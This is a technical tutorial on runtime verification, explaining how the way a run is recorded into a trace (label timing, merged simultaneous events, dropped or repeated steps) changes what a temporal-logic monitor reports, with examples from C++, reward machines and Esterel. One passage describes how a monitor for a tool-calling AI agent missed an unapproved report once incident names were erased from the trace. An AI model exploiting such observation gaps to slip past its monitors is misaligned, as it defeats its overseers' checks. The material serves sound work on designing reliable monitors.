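# How time steps and simultaneous actions change what a runtime monitor counts as a violation

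## What a runtime monitor sees and what counts as a violation

Runtime verification checks a system against a precisely stated rule, either while the system runs or afterwards from its logs. A program called a monitor reads a record of what the system did and reports whether the system broke the rule. Monitoring checks one execution at a time, whereas a proof about the design would cover all of them. But monitoring also works on systems whose insides nobody can inspect. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) dates the runtime verification research community to a 2001 workshop, though work on monitoring is much older. The methods are usually applied to software, hardware and sensor networks. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applied them to products built on language models, with rules such as shipping goods only after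 confirming payment.

### From a run to a trace

A run is the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T of what the system actually did, where each s is a state of the system and its surroundings and each a is an action that leads from one state to the next. The monitor reads the run only through its trace, a sequence of labels that a labelling function produces from the run. Each position in the trace is a step, and its label is the set of basic facts that hold at that step. If the only facts of interest are "locked" and "write", there are four possible labels, from the empty set to {locked, write}.

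Both parts of this translation involve choices. Alamdari and colleagues let the labelling function use the whole history of inputs and outputs, since one reply from a language model may reveal only some of the relevant facts. The function can be anything from a unit test to a second language model. What counts as a step is also flexible; in their example of a model writing text, each sentence is a step.

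A runtime monitor is usually a finite automaton. It has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a transition function that determines the next state based on the current state and the label just read, and an output for each state. It reads one label per step, and its current state is its only record of the past.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give an example from C++. A C++ program sets up its global objects before its main function begins, in an order that the language leaves undefined. A thread started during that phase may try to use a lock that does not exist yet. The rule is therefore that no thread may start ("spawn") before the program has finished initialising ("init"). The monitor needs three states. It begins in a state whose output is "inconclusive" and stays there as long as the labels contain neither spawn nor init.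 A label with spawn but without init moves it permanently to "violated". Any label that contains init moves it permanently to "satisfied".

### Temporal operators

Engineers commonly write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for order in time to "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "implies" (→).

- G p, "always p": p holds at every step from here on. G(red light → stop) is the rule of always stopping at red lights.
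- X p, "next p": p holds at the following step. For a traffic light, G(green → X yellow) means that yellow comes directly after green.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step. Under G(invoice → F paid) the customer may pay an invoice the same day or months later, but must pay it.
- O≤k p, "once within k steps": p holds now or held at one of the k steps before. G(write → O≤2 approval) permits a write only if an approval came at the same step or at one of the two preceding ones.
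- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that one. The C++ rule is ¬spawn U init.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, spells out the bounded past operator as a chain of alternatives: p holds now, or it held one step ago, or two steps ago, and so on up to k steps ago. All five operators count positions in the trace rather than seconds, and X refers to whatever the recorder wrote next.

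### Safety properties, missed violations and false alarms

At any moment a monitor has only a finite piece of the run to go on, which limits the rules it can refute. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition of the rules for which a finite piece is always enough. Treat a rule P as the set of infinite executions that obey it. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ lies in P:

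σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[..i]β ∉ P.

In plain words, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it.

G(write → O≤2 approval) is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can make an unapproved write approved. G(invoice → F paid) is not, because the customer can always pay later, so a monitor for it would return "inconclusive" forever. Adding a deadline of thirty steps makes it a safety property, but then we have to define a step. The C++ rule can be violated in both ways: an early thread breaks it at a definite moment, while a program that never finishes initialising breaks it without a monitor ever being able to detect the violation. What follows considers only the early thread.

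A monitor misses a violation when it passes behaviour that breaches the intended rule, and raises a false alarm when it reports behaviour that complies. Soundness and completeness are related terms. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), a monitor is sound if it rejects only traces that violate the property and accepts only traces that satisfy it, and complete if it detects every violating and every satisfying trace. Both guarantees relate verdicts to traces, whereas missed violations and false alarms, as meant here, are mismatches between the verdict and what the system did. Even a monitor that gives the correct verdict on every trace can therefore make either error if the trace misrepresents the run.

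### Reporting and blocking

A basic monitor only reports violations, while an enforcement mechanism stops the system before it breaks the rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to commit a violation, such as sending a message after reading a file. He proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

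Enforcers cannot enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Such an enforcer can uphold a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot uphold a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units. That rule is also a safety property, but the violation happens at a tick, which the enforcer cannot prevent. A monitor can still report the late delivery.

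Errors also do more harm when a monitor can block actions. A false alarm wastes someone's attention if the monitor only reports violations, but it stops legitimate work if the monitor is an enforcer. Basin and colleagues therefore require an enforcer to prevent every execution that breaks the policy (soundness) and to terminate none that complies (transparency).

### The observation convention

Suppose a C++ program starts a thread and finishes initialising one millisecond later. A recorder that opens a new step for every event produces the trace {spawn}, {init}, and the three-state monitor reports a violation at the first label. A recorder that opens a new step every ten milliseconds will probably put both events in the same step and produce the single label {spawn, init}. Because that label contains init, the monitor moves to "satisfied" and stays there. The program's behaviour, the formula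 and the automaton are the same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because the recorders divide time into steps differently.

The observation convention is the set of rules that turn real behaviour into a trace. These rules specify when the recorder reads the facts, what advances the step count, and how the recorder orders simultaneous events. A verdict depends on both the formula and this convention, but people usually write down only the formula.

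Theorists can leave the convention open because their general results hold for any representation of executions. Schneider calls the choice of representation "irrelevant here" and accepts sequences of actions, program states or state/action pairs. Basin and colleagues take the same view, and in their worked examples they assume for ease of exposition that no two actions happen simultaneously. The convention begins to matter when somebody writes a formula such as ¬spawn U init for an actual program.

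In the field's primer, Bartocci and colleagues warn that a specification's meaning depends on whether each position in a trace holds one event or a set of events. A language that allows only one event at a time implicitly assumes that seeing one event rules out any other at the same position. They also call a purely ordinal notion of time "fragile", using the example of a rule that red should follow green. If "follow" means "come at the next step", the traces "green, green, red" and "green, pedestrian button, red" both break the rule, even though the light changed correctly from green to red in each.

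A footnote by Alpern and Schneider gives an even older example, the rule that the value of x differs in any two successive states. Recording a single state twice in a row violates this rule. Leslie Lamport's earlier definition of safety assumed that repeating a state never changes whether a property holds, so it excluded such rules. Alpern and Schneider thought the rule should count as a safety property and worded their definition to include it.

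This kind of error differs from two more familiar ones. The first is a wrong formula, which misstates the intention. If the engineer had written F init, the formula would allow threads to start early however the events were recorded, and only a new formula would help. The second is a buggy monitor, which mishandles a correct formula, for example because a coding mistake maps the label {spawn} to "satisfied". Tests on sample traces catch such bugs, and engineers largely avoid them by generating monitors automatically. Bauer and colleagues prove that their generated monitors give the right verdict on every finite trace. An error in the convention can remain even when the formula expresses the intention and the automaton computes the formula's value correctly, because the trace has lost the order of two events before the automaton reads it.

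The soundness theorem of Alamdari and colleagues explicitly depends on this earlier stage, since it assumes a "perfect labeling function", one that assigns every relevant fact and no incorrect one. This definition doesn't settle which facts hold "at" a step when they change during that step.

The engineer could switch to the stricter formula ¬spawn U (init ∧ ¬spawn), where ∧ is "and", which rejects the merged label {spawn, init}. This catches a program that starts a thread before it finishes initialising, but it also raises a false alarm on a program that finishes initialising and starts its first thread a millisecond later, which the rule was meant to permit. No other formula does better on that label, because the two programs produce the same trace.

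### A test for a harmless convention

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a paper on monitoring AI agents that call tools, turns this difficulty into an exact condition. Let H be the set of behaviours that can occur in a given deployment. For a behaviour τ in H, let b(τ) be the intended answer, for instance 1 if τ complies with the rule and 0 if it does not, and let obs(τ) be the trace that reaches the monitor. The observation function obs is sufficient for b on H if

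for all τ, τ′ in H: obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′).

The function obs is sufficient if any two behaviours in H with the same trace also have the same answer under b. A monitor is exact if it computes a function m from traces to answers with m(obs(τ)) = b(τ) for every τ in H. Such a function exists if and only if obs is sufficient.

To prove this, suppose first that m exists, and take two behaviours with the same trace. The function receives the same input for both, so it returns the same answer. That answer is correct for both by assumption, so their intended answers agree, as the condition requires. Now suppose the condition holds. For each trace w that can occur, pick any behaviour τ with obs(τ) = w and set m(w) = b(τ). The choice of τ doesn't matter, because every behaviour with the trace w has the same intended answer. So m is well defined and correct on all of H. In Ferrando's setting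 the behaviours are sequences of recorded events, but the proof doesn't depend on this, so it also holds for runs.

Suppose an agent may send a report about an incident only after somebody has approved reporting on that incident. If it obtains approval only for incident A, it may report on A, but reporting on B is a violation. If the trace omits the incident names, both behaviours appear as "approve, report", so any monitor that reads this trace must pass both or reject both. When Ferrando erased the names in a working system, the monitor let the unapproved report through. An enforcer could prevent this by refusing whenever the trace is ambiguous, but it would then block the legitimate report as well.

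Dropping events that a rule doesn't mention can still change the verdict. Under G(write → O≤2 approval), the behaviour approve, read, read, write is a violation because the approval is three steps back. If the recorder drops the reads, the trace becomes approve, write. The approval is now only one step back, so the monitor finds no violation. Ferrando warns that filtering events for speed also changes the number of steps the rule counts.

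A step in which the observer sees nothing can still carry information. In an example from Bollig, an observer sees a fact p at every step except the one at which a hidden error occurs, where it sees nothing. If the observer receives empty steps, it can detect the error from the missing p. Bollig also describes the alternative, in which the observer receives only non-empty steps. It then cannot tell the faulty run from a healthy one.

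Sufficiency depends on the rule and the deployment. Leaving out the incident names is harmless if the agent only ever handles one incident, because the troublesome pair cannot arise. The condition concerns only information. It does not specify how to build the monitor or guarantee that a finite automaton can implement m.

The convention for recording a run s₀, a₀, …, s_T involves three choices, and each can give the same record to behaviours that should get different verdicts. The first is when to read the facts, since a fact such as "locked" may hold before an action but not after it, or the reverse. The second is how to record simultaneous actions, which can be put into one label, placed in some order, or each checked against the same earlier state. The third is whether to divide time into steps by action, event or clock, which determines what X and O≤k count and how much can happen unseen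 between two labels.

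## Labels taken before, after or across a step

The rule G(write → locked) permits a program to write to a file only while the file is locked. Suppose the file starts out unlocked and the program performs two actions on it. Lock-and-write takes the lock and then writes. Write-and-unlock writes and then releases the lock. The run is

unlocked, lock-and-write, locked, write-and-unlock, unlocked.

Each action becomes one step of the trace, so there are two labels, and both contain "write". Whether they also contain "locked" depends on which state the recorder reads. A pre-state label takes its facts from the state before the action, and a post-state label takes them from the state after it. A transition label draws on both states and the action. With transition labels, the recorder might include "locked" only if the file is locked both before and after the action, or it might include "locked"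 if the file is locked at either time.

| The label contains "locked" if the file is locked | Label of lock-and-write | Label of write-and-unlock | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the action | {write} | {locked, write} | one, at lock-and-write |
| after the action | {locked, write} | {write} | one, at write-and-unlock |
| before and after | {write} | {write} | two |
| before or after | {locked, write} | {locked, write} | none |

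The right verdict depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep two programs from writing at once, both actions comply, because the program holds the lock during each write. Only the "before or after" reading gives the right verdicts on this run, but it fails on others. For example, a faulty action called write-and-lock writes first and takes the lock afterwards. It also leads from unlocked to locked, so its label is {locked, write} and the monitor passes an unprotected write. The "before and after" reading can miss an unprotected write too, because an action can start with the lock held, release it, write, and take it again before ending.

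By Ferrando's condition, therefore, the lock's value before and after an action is not enough to check this rule, because lock-and-write and write-and-lock get the same label but should get different verdicts. One remedy is to include the action's name in the label, if the name reveals the order of events. Another is to record lock, write and unlock as separate actions. The file is then locked both before and after each write, and all four readings agree. Splitting an action requires recording the events inside it, which is often impossible, for example when a synchronous language treats a whole reaction as one instant or when an AI agent's log shows only completed tool calls.

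Some rules clearly need labels from one particular side of a step. Roughly, conditions for being allowed to act should be checked in the state before the step, and limits on results in the state after it. Suppose only a logged-in user may delete an account, and deleting the account also ends the session. Under post-state labels, every legitimate deletion violates G(delete → logged in), so this rule needs pre-state labels. Now suppose no withdrawal may leave an account overdrawn. If a customer with 50 euros withdraws 80, the account is in credit before the withdrawal and overdrawn after it, so G(withdraw → in credit) catches the violation only with post-state labels.

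### Two ways to run an automaton beside a system

The same choice appears in the rule for updating a monitor. Let q be the automaton's current state, δ its transition function, and L(s) the set of facts that hold in the system state s. When an action takes the system from s to s′, the automaton can move in two ways:

- pre-state rule: q′ = δ(q, L(s))
- post-state rule: q′ = δ(q, L(s′))

A run s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T has T actions and so T updates. The pre-state rule reads every state except s_T, and the post-state rule reads every state except s₀.

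For a rule about states alone, such as "the reactor is never too hot", the choice between the pre-state and post-state update rules affects only when the monitor reports a violation and whether it checks the first and last states. Suppose the reactor is too hot in state s_k, strictly between s₀ and s_T. Under the post-state rule, the monitor reports this when action a_{k−1} brings the system into s_k. Under the pre-state rule, it reports this one action later, when a_k takes the system out of s_k, so if a_k comes an hour later, the report does too. If the reactor is too hot only in s₀, the monitor misses it under the post-state rule, and if the reactor is too hot only in s_T, the monitor misses it under the pre-state rule.

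For a rule that mixes states and actions, the automaton reads each action a together with L(s) under one convention and with L(s′) under the other. The verdicts can therefore differ at any step where the action changes a fact that the rule mentions, as it does at both steps of the lock run.

### Converting one into the other

The state after one action is also the state before the next, so traces with pre-state and post-state labels contain mostly the same information, shifted by one position. With pre-state labels, the formula G(write → X locked) checks the lock after each write. With post-state labels, G(write → Y locked) checks the lock before each write, where Y p means that p held at the previous step.

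This works only if the labels separate facts about states from facts about actions, since only the state facts move. It also requires that nothing changes the state between one action and the next. If another program can release the lock in that gap, the state after a write may differ from the state before the following action, so neither can replace the other.

An engineer can also convert the automaton instead of the formula. An automaton designed for pre-state labels can run on post-state labels if it stores the state facts ℓ from the previous label. When it reads an action a with new state facts ℓ′, it moves to δ(q, ℓ ∪ {a}) and then replaces ℓ with ℓ′. With n state facts, this can multiply the number of internal states by 2ⁿ. In the opposite direction, the automaton has to store the latest action until the next label supplies the resulting state facts, so every verdict arrives one step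 late.

Neither conversion can supply the state missing at the end of the trace. With pre-state labels, the lock run gives {write}, {locked, write}. Checking G(write → X locked) at the second label requires the state after write-and-unlock, which the trace doesn't contain. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes the two conventions that temporal logic for finite traces has for this situation. "Strong next" is false at the last step because there is no next step, while "weak next" is true there because it doesn't require one. A monitor using strong next reports a violation at write-and-unlock. This matches the post-state verdict only by coincidence, because the monitor would report the same violation if the last action had been an ordinary write that left the file locked. A monitor using weak next misses the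 violation.

A run with T actions has T + 1 states, so a trace with only T state labels leaves one out. If the labels are pre-state, the missing state is s_T, and the trace needs one more label at the end with the facts of s_T and no action. A trace with post-state labels instead needs an extra label at the beginning with the facts of s₀.

### What published definitions do

Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) includes this extra label. Model checking examines all possible runs of a system in advance. To do this, Baier and Katoen build a "product", a combined system whose states each pair a system state with an automaton state. When the system moves from s to t, the automaton reads L(t), as in the post-state rule. It also reads L(s₀) before any action happens, so n actions produce n + 1 readings and no state's label is skipped.

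Baier and Katoen's traffic-light example shows why the first reading matters. A German traffic light goes from red to red-and-yellow, then green, yellow and back to red. The rule requires yellow directly before every red phase. They label the red state {red} and the yellow state {yellow}, and give the other two states an empty label. A light that starts at green obeys the rule. If it starts at red, it breaks the rule immediately because nothing came before, and this violation appears in the product's initial state.

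Without the initial reading, the automaton would receive an empty label, another empty label, {yellow} and {red}, and would miss the violation. A light that starts at yellow and then turns red obeys the rule, but the automaton would receive {red} first and raise a false alarm. Dropping one state can therefore cause either error, even when the rule is only about states.

In the product that *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) defines for systems with random outcomes, the automaton also reads the initial state first. Other definitions follow the pre-state rule. In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019), the automaton reads the facts of the current state together with the action that leaves it. *Simulation under Arbitrary Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) uses a logic with both states and events, in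 which an event holds at a position if it is the first event of the remaining path, so an action is again paired with the state before it. Under either definition, lock-and-write violates G(write → locked) and write-and-unlock does not.

In Baier and Katoen's product, labels come only from states, so a rule about writing can be checked only if the states record writes. If a state records that the last action was a write, "write" appears next to the lock's value after the write, and the verdicts match the post-state row of the table. If it records that the next action will be a write, the verdicts match the pre-state row. The engineer makes this choice when modelling the system, and it doesn't appear in the formula.

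A third type of definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a finite automaton that determines the agent's reward, so the reward can depend on what the agent did earlier. In the paper's running example, an agent on an office grid earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The labelling function takes the whole triple (s, a, s′), and the machine moves from its state u to δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)).

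A function of the triple can express every row of the lock table, because it can define "locked" by looking at s, at s′ or at both. The function's code therefore sets the convention, and two engineers who both label triples may still choose different ones. The machine starts in a fixed state u₀ and reads its first label only after the first action. In the office example, the event "coffee" occurs when the agent is at the coffee location. If the function takes the location from s′, and the agent starts there, the event is not recorded until the agent leaves and returns. If the function counts the location in either state, one visit usually appears in two successive labels, first when the agent arrives and again when it leaves. The repeated label doesn't affect the task of fetching coffee, but a rule that counts visits would count that visit twice.

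Researchers still use both kinds of label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) labels triples and requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, which is Ferrando's sufficiency condition applied to rewards. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) label single states. A label on a single state doesn't show which of the two update rules applies, so a reader has to find the rule before working out what a formula means.

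### Facts about states and facts about actions

An engineer could try to avoid the pairing problem by writing rules about states only or about actions only. This loses little expressive power. De Nicola and Vaandrager (1990), in *Action versus state based logics for transition systems*, introduced a logic of actions and showed that it can express essentially the same things as CTL*, a standard logic of states that extends linear temporal logic with statements about alternative futures. They translated both systems and formulas in each direction. *State/event based versus purely Action or State based Logics* proves that UCTL, a logic that can mention both states and actions, can express no more than its more common fragments, and that the same is true of a richer version of UCTL.

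These results require translating the system along with the formula, and the translation also involves choosing whether a transition takes its label from the state before it or the state after it. In *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation* (1995), De Nicola and Vaandrager move a system's labels from its states to its transitions. Each transition takes the label of the state it leads to, unless the state it leaves has the same label, in which case the transition becomes invisible.

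Each transition carries only the label of its target, so the translated behaviour omits the starting state's label. This is the s₀ problem, here in a proof unrelated to monitoring. In De Nicola and Vaandrager's theorem, two states of the original system are therefore equivalent exactly when they have the same label and their translated versions are equivalent.

The translation also hides some actions. If the states record only whether the file is locked, an ordinary write is hidden because it leaves the label unchanged. Adding the fact "the last action was a write" makes the first such write visible, but not a second write directly after it, which leads to a state with the same label. This is harmless for G(write → locked), because the second write would get the same verdict as the first, but a monitor for a rule that allows one write per approval would miss the second write.

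De Nicola and Vaandrager call the reverse construction, from labels on transitions to labels on states, "less straightforward". Different actions can lead to the same state, so a state cannot always be labelled with the one action that led to it. A monitor avoids this difficulty because it reads a single run, in which each visit to a state has its own position and, except at the start, exactly one action leading to it.

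### Repeated states

Besides reading the state on the wrong side of an action, a recorder may log the same state several times, for instance when it takes a reading every second and nothing changes. In *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983), Lamport introduced the assumption that such repetition makes no difference, which is called invariance under stuttering. He considers it vital for any logic of specifications.

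Two infinite traces are stuttering equivalent if they differ only by finite consecutive repetitions of elements. Merz (2026), in *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance*, a computer-checked treatment of the theory, gives the example of repeating abbccca forever and repeating aaaabc forever, which both become abcabc… once consecutive repetitions are merged. Repeating abac is not equivalent to repeating aaaabcc, because the first trace has an extra a between b and c. A rule is stutter invariant if it gives the same verdict on any two equivalent traces.

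Every formula built from G, F and U without X is stutter invariant. Duplicating a position in a trace produces two copies with the same label, so the same basic facts hold at both. Whether F p or p U q holds depends on whether a suitable position exists later and on what holds before it, and the extra copy changes neither. But the truth of X p can change, because it depends on the next position, and the position after the first copy is now the second copy.

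In *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator*, Peled and Wilke (1997) proved the converse, that any stutter-invariant rule expressible in linear temporal logic has a formula without X. A formula that contains X may therefore still be stutter-invariant. For example, F(p ∧ X ¬p) means that p holds at some step and fails at the next. It is equivalent to F(p ∧ F ¬p), because if p holds at one step and fails at a later one, it must go from holding to failing between two consecutive steps. Stutter invariance also lets verification tools use a technique that shrinks the model they have to search, as *Events in Linear-Time Properties* explains.

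The traffic-light rule is not stutter invariant. If the recorder takes two readings during a red phase, the trace contains yellow, red, red. The second red reading comes directly after red, so the monitor raises a false alarm. For an ordinary light without a red-and-yellow phase, the engineer could write G(green → (¬red U yellow)), which means that once the light is green, red stays off until yellow has come. Extra readings don't affect this formula. Unlike the original rule, it requires yellow to come eventually after green.

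Rules that count steps have the same weakness. Under G(write → O≤2 approval), an extra reading can put a valid approval more than two steps before the write and cause a false alarm.

Stutter invariance protects only against repeated labels. If the recorder takes readings too rarely, it may miss a state, such as a brief unlocked period. When labels contain actions, an extra reading taken while no action occurs may also fail to count as a repetition. For example, the rule that a vehicle must brake in every control cycle until it stops can be written as brake U stopped. An extra reading between two cycles contains no "brake", so it violates the formula even though the formula has no X.

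Stutter invariance also doesn't determine whether to take labels from before or after an action. G(write → locked) contains no X and is stutter invariant, yet it gives four different results on the lock run. The traces {write}, {locked, write} and {locked, write}, {write} contain the same label sets in a different order, so they are not stuttering equivalent.

Lamport later designed a logic that deals with both problems. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) keeps "always" as its only temporal operator but allows formulas about pairs of successive states. A plain variable refers to the state before the step and a primed one to the state after it. The lock rule could then say that at every step

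file′ ≠ file → locked ∧ locked′.

The engineer has to write locked, locked′ or both, so the rule shows whether the label is taken before the step, after it or across it. Repeating a state is harmless because the file doesn't change, which makes the condition true automatically. However, a write that stores what the file already contained looks the same as no write.

### How people misread steps

Even with a well-documented trace, the person writing the rule may be wrong about which step a formula refers to. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied such mistakes in four rounds in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). The first round, with 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university, produced questions for the later rounds. The second tested 57 students from the next year's course, and the third tested 29 researchers who had seen linear temporal logic before, most of whom worked in formal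 methods. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether short traces satisfied a formula. Most questions concerned a panel of coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

In a 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues added finite traces. They tested students from two years of a UK course on self-programming agents, as well as people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logic. US students in an embedded-systems course answered questions about ordinary infinite traces, first after only reading their textbook and again after a lecture.

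| Group | People | Wrong: formula to English | Wrong: English to formula | Wrong: judging a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% | – |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% | – |
| US logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% | – |
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% | 2% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% | 3% |
| Finite-trace symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% | 8% |
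| US embedded-systems students, before the lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| US embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of answers, and the groups did not all get the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium participants also had only 15 minutes if they wanted to finish on the spot. But writing a formula was the hardest of these tasks for every group, including the experts, and it is what engineers do when they set up a monitor.

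Many of the errors had nothing to do with timing. In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. The errors most relevant here are those that place a correct condition at the wrong step. The study counted 24 of these in translations into English, 17 in written formulas and 8 in judgements about traces. Its summary calls this the most common error in translating into English, but it ranks second in the study's counts, behind 34 cases of people forgetting that p U q requires q to happen eventually.

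In one version of the wrong-step error, which occurred in 13 cases, people writing a formula assumed that the right-hand side of an implication applied to the next step. Someone who makes this mistake with the lock rule reads G(write → locked) as G(write → X locked). If the trace has pre-state labels, that person expects the monitor to check the lock after the write, but it checks the lock before the write. The English wording caused another ambiguity. Asked to formalise "Blue will turn on", some participants described a change from off to on, which is a fact about a transition. The researchers had meant only that the light is on now or later, which is a fact about a state. Greenman and colleagues accepted the participants' reading as reasonable.

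People also disagree about whether the first condition can still hold at the step where the second becomes true. Some participants thought that "Red U Green" requires red to go off when green comes on, but the formula allows both lights to be on at that step. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about turning these findings into teaching tools, uses the same ambiguity as an opening example.

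In the finite-trace questions of the 2024 study, the most common identifiable error, with 31 cases, was about the length of the trace. Some people took red ∧ ¬X blue to mean that the second state must not be blue. This implies that there is a second state, but the formula also accepts a trace that ends after the first. In seven answers, people missed that G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) rules out every finite trace with a red light, because each red light requires another one two steps later. Both mistakes concern the final step, which also causes trouble when an engineer converts pre-state labels to post-state ones. In 23 cases, embedded-systems students also took X to cover a stretch of time, for instance reading X X X red as "red for three steps".

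The participants worked without the checking tools that engineers normally have, which may have raised the error rates. But the formulas were short, and the traces consisted only of states. Participants never had to work out whether a label described the moment before or after an action, so the studies don't measure how often people get that wrong.

Greenman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that specification languages could let writers name a step and refer back to it. In 2024 they proposed that tools should show writers which trace lengths a formula accepts. Both would help with errors about position. For the lock rule, a recorder that uses transition labels can go further and provide two separate facts, "locked before" and "locked after", so that the rule's writer has to choose between them.

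## Synchronous languages: monitors that react within the same instant

A recorder has to choose between pre-state and post-state labels because an action leads from one state to another. In a synchronous programming language, by contrast, a program reads all its inputs and produces all its outputs in one logical moment, called an instant. Each instant is one step of the trace, so an input and the program's response to it share a label.

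Three synchronous languages appeared in France in the early 1980s. Esterel suits programs that mainly make control decisions, while Lustre and Signal suit programs that compute continuously from streams of data. *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling* (Berry and Rieg, 2019) lists avionics, nuclear plants and trains among the languages' uses.

### When a reaction counts as instantaneous

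Under the synchrony hypothesis, a reaction takes no time. The inputs don't change during the instant, and the outputs appear in the same instant. All parts of the program, including a monitor, receive the same inputs, which Berry and Rieg call the key to making parallel programs deterministic.

A real computer needs some time for every reaction. Berry (2000), in *The Esterel v5 Language Primer*, explains when engineers can ignore that time. Let t(n) be the moment when the inputs of instant n arrive, and t′(n) the moment when the program delivers its outputs. The implementation behaves properly if

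t(n) < t′(n) < t(n + 1) for every n,

so each reaction must finish before the next inputs arrive. If inputs arrive at least 10 milliseconds apart and no reaction takes longer than 9, the program qualifies. Finding the longest reaction time is fairly easy for a circuit but much harder for software, because modern processors run the same code at varying speeds.

The inputs must also stay fixed during the reaction. With the C code that the Esterel compiler generates, the surrounding software sets the inputs and then calls the reaction function. It must not set another input until that function returns.

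If a reaction takes too long, the surrounding software has to drop the next inputs or delay them. Delayed inputs may end up together in one instant, which loses their order, just as a slow recorder merged "spawn" and "init" in the C++ example. If an input changes during a reaction, different parts of the program can read different values. For example, a program may write to a locked file, and the lock may disappear before the monitor runs in the same reaction. The monitor then detects a write without a lock and raises a false alarm.

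### Observers that run beside the program

Engineers who use synchronous languages often write a monitor as a synchronous observer, an ordinary program that runs in lockstep with the system. It reads the system's inputs and outputs and computes one true-or-false value at every instant. If the system breaks the rule at some instant, the value is false at that same instant.

Halbwachs and Raymond, in *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, give the example of a rule that every danger must be followed by an alarm before the next deadline. Their Lustre observer has two equations:

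```
wait = if alarm then false
       else if danger then true
       else (false -> pre(wait))
ok   = not (deadline and wait)
```

pre(wait) is the value of "wait" in the previous instant, and "false ->" supplies a value for the first instant. A danger switches "wait" on, an alarm switches it off, and a deadline that arrives while it is on is a violation.

Under the equations, an alarm in the same instant as the danger counts as a response to it, and an alarm in the same instant as the deadline is in time. If a danger and a deadline coincide without an alarm, the observer reports a violation immediately, although "the next deadline" could also mean the first deadline after that instant.

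If the engineer changes the second equation to use the previous value of "wait", the observer no longer reports a violation when a deadline coincides with a new danger, but it does report one when an alarm coincides with the deadline. This is the same choice as between pre-state and post-state labels, applied to the observer's memory.

Halbwachs and Raymond also write an observer for an assumption about the system's surroundings, that a deadline never occurs earlier than two cycles after a danger. Their equation is

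```
ok = not deadline or
     (true -> pre(not danger and (true -> pre(not danger))))
```

When a deadline occurs, this equation checks the two preceding cycles but not the current one. It therefore forbids a deadline one or two cycles after a danger but allows one in the same cycle as the danger. The English sentence forbids a deadline in the same cycle or one cycle later, and allows one two cycles later. A system that always sounds the alarm one cycle after a danger obeys the rule under the English assumption, but fails under the equation because a danger and a deadline can coincide.

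Halbwachs and Raymond use observers mainly before a system goes into service. Their tool Lesar searches the states that the system and its observers can reach together, and Lurette generates test inputs while an observer checks the results. But an observer is an executable program, so it can also run in the finished system. It doesn't affect the system's behaviour as long as it only reads signals and the combined reaction still finishes in time.

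### Four ways to stop a program

A monitor that enforces a rule may have to stop the program, and Esterel offers several ways to do so. Edwards (2002), in *The Synchronous Language Esterel*, a set of lecture slides, uses this example:

```
abort
  pause; pause; emit A
when B;
emit C
```

The statement "pause" ends the work for the current instant, and "emit A" makes the signal A present in that instant. If B never occurs, the program outputs nothing at instants 0 and 1. At instant 2 it emits A, leaves the abort statement and emits C, all in the same instant. If B interrupts the body of the abort statement, the program abandons the body and emits C right away.

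Plain "abort" ignores B in the instant the statement starts. If B occurs in a later instant, the body doesn't run at all in that instant, which is called strong abortion. With "weak abort", the body runs one last time in that instant. Writing "when immediate B" makes either form respond to B in the starting instant too. The table shows the outputs if B occurs exactly once.

| Form | B at instant 0 | B at instant 1 | B at instant 2 |
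|---|---|---|---|
| abort | A and C at 2 | C at 1 | C at 2 |
| weak abort | A and C at 2 | C at 1 | A and C at 2 |
| abort, immediate | C at 0 | C at 1 | C at 2 |
| weak abort, immediate | C at 0 | C at 1 | A and C at 2 |

Suppose B means that somebody has withdrawn permission to write, and A is a write. If the rule forbids writing from the instant of withdrawal onwards, only the immediate strong form satisfies it in all three cases. With plain "abort", the default, the program ignores a withdrawal at instant 0 and writes two instants later. With either weak form, it writes in the same instant as the withdrawal. If the rule lets the program complete what it is doing, the immediate weak form is the right one.

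The two immediate forms agree at instant 0 only because the body emits nothing then. If the body began with "emit D", the weak form would output both D and C at instant 0, while the strong form would output only C.

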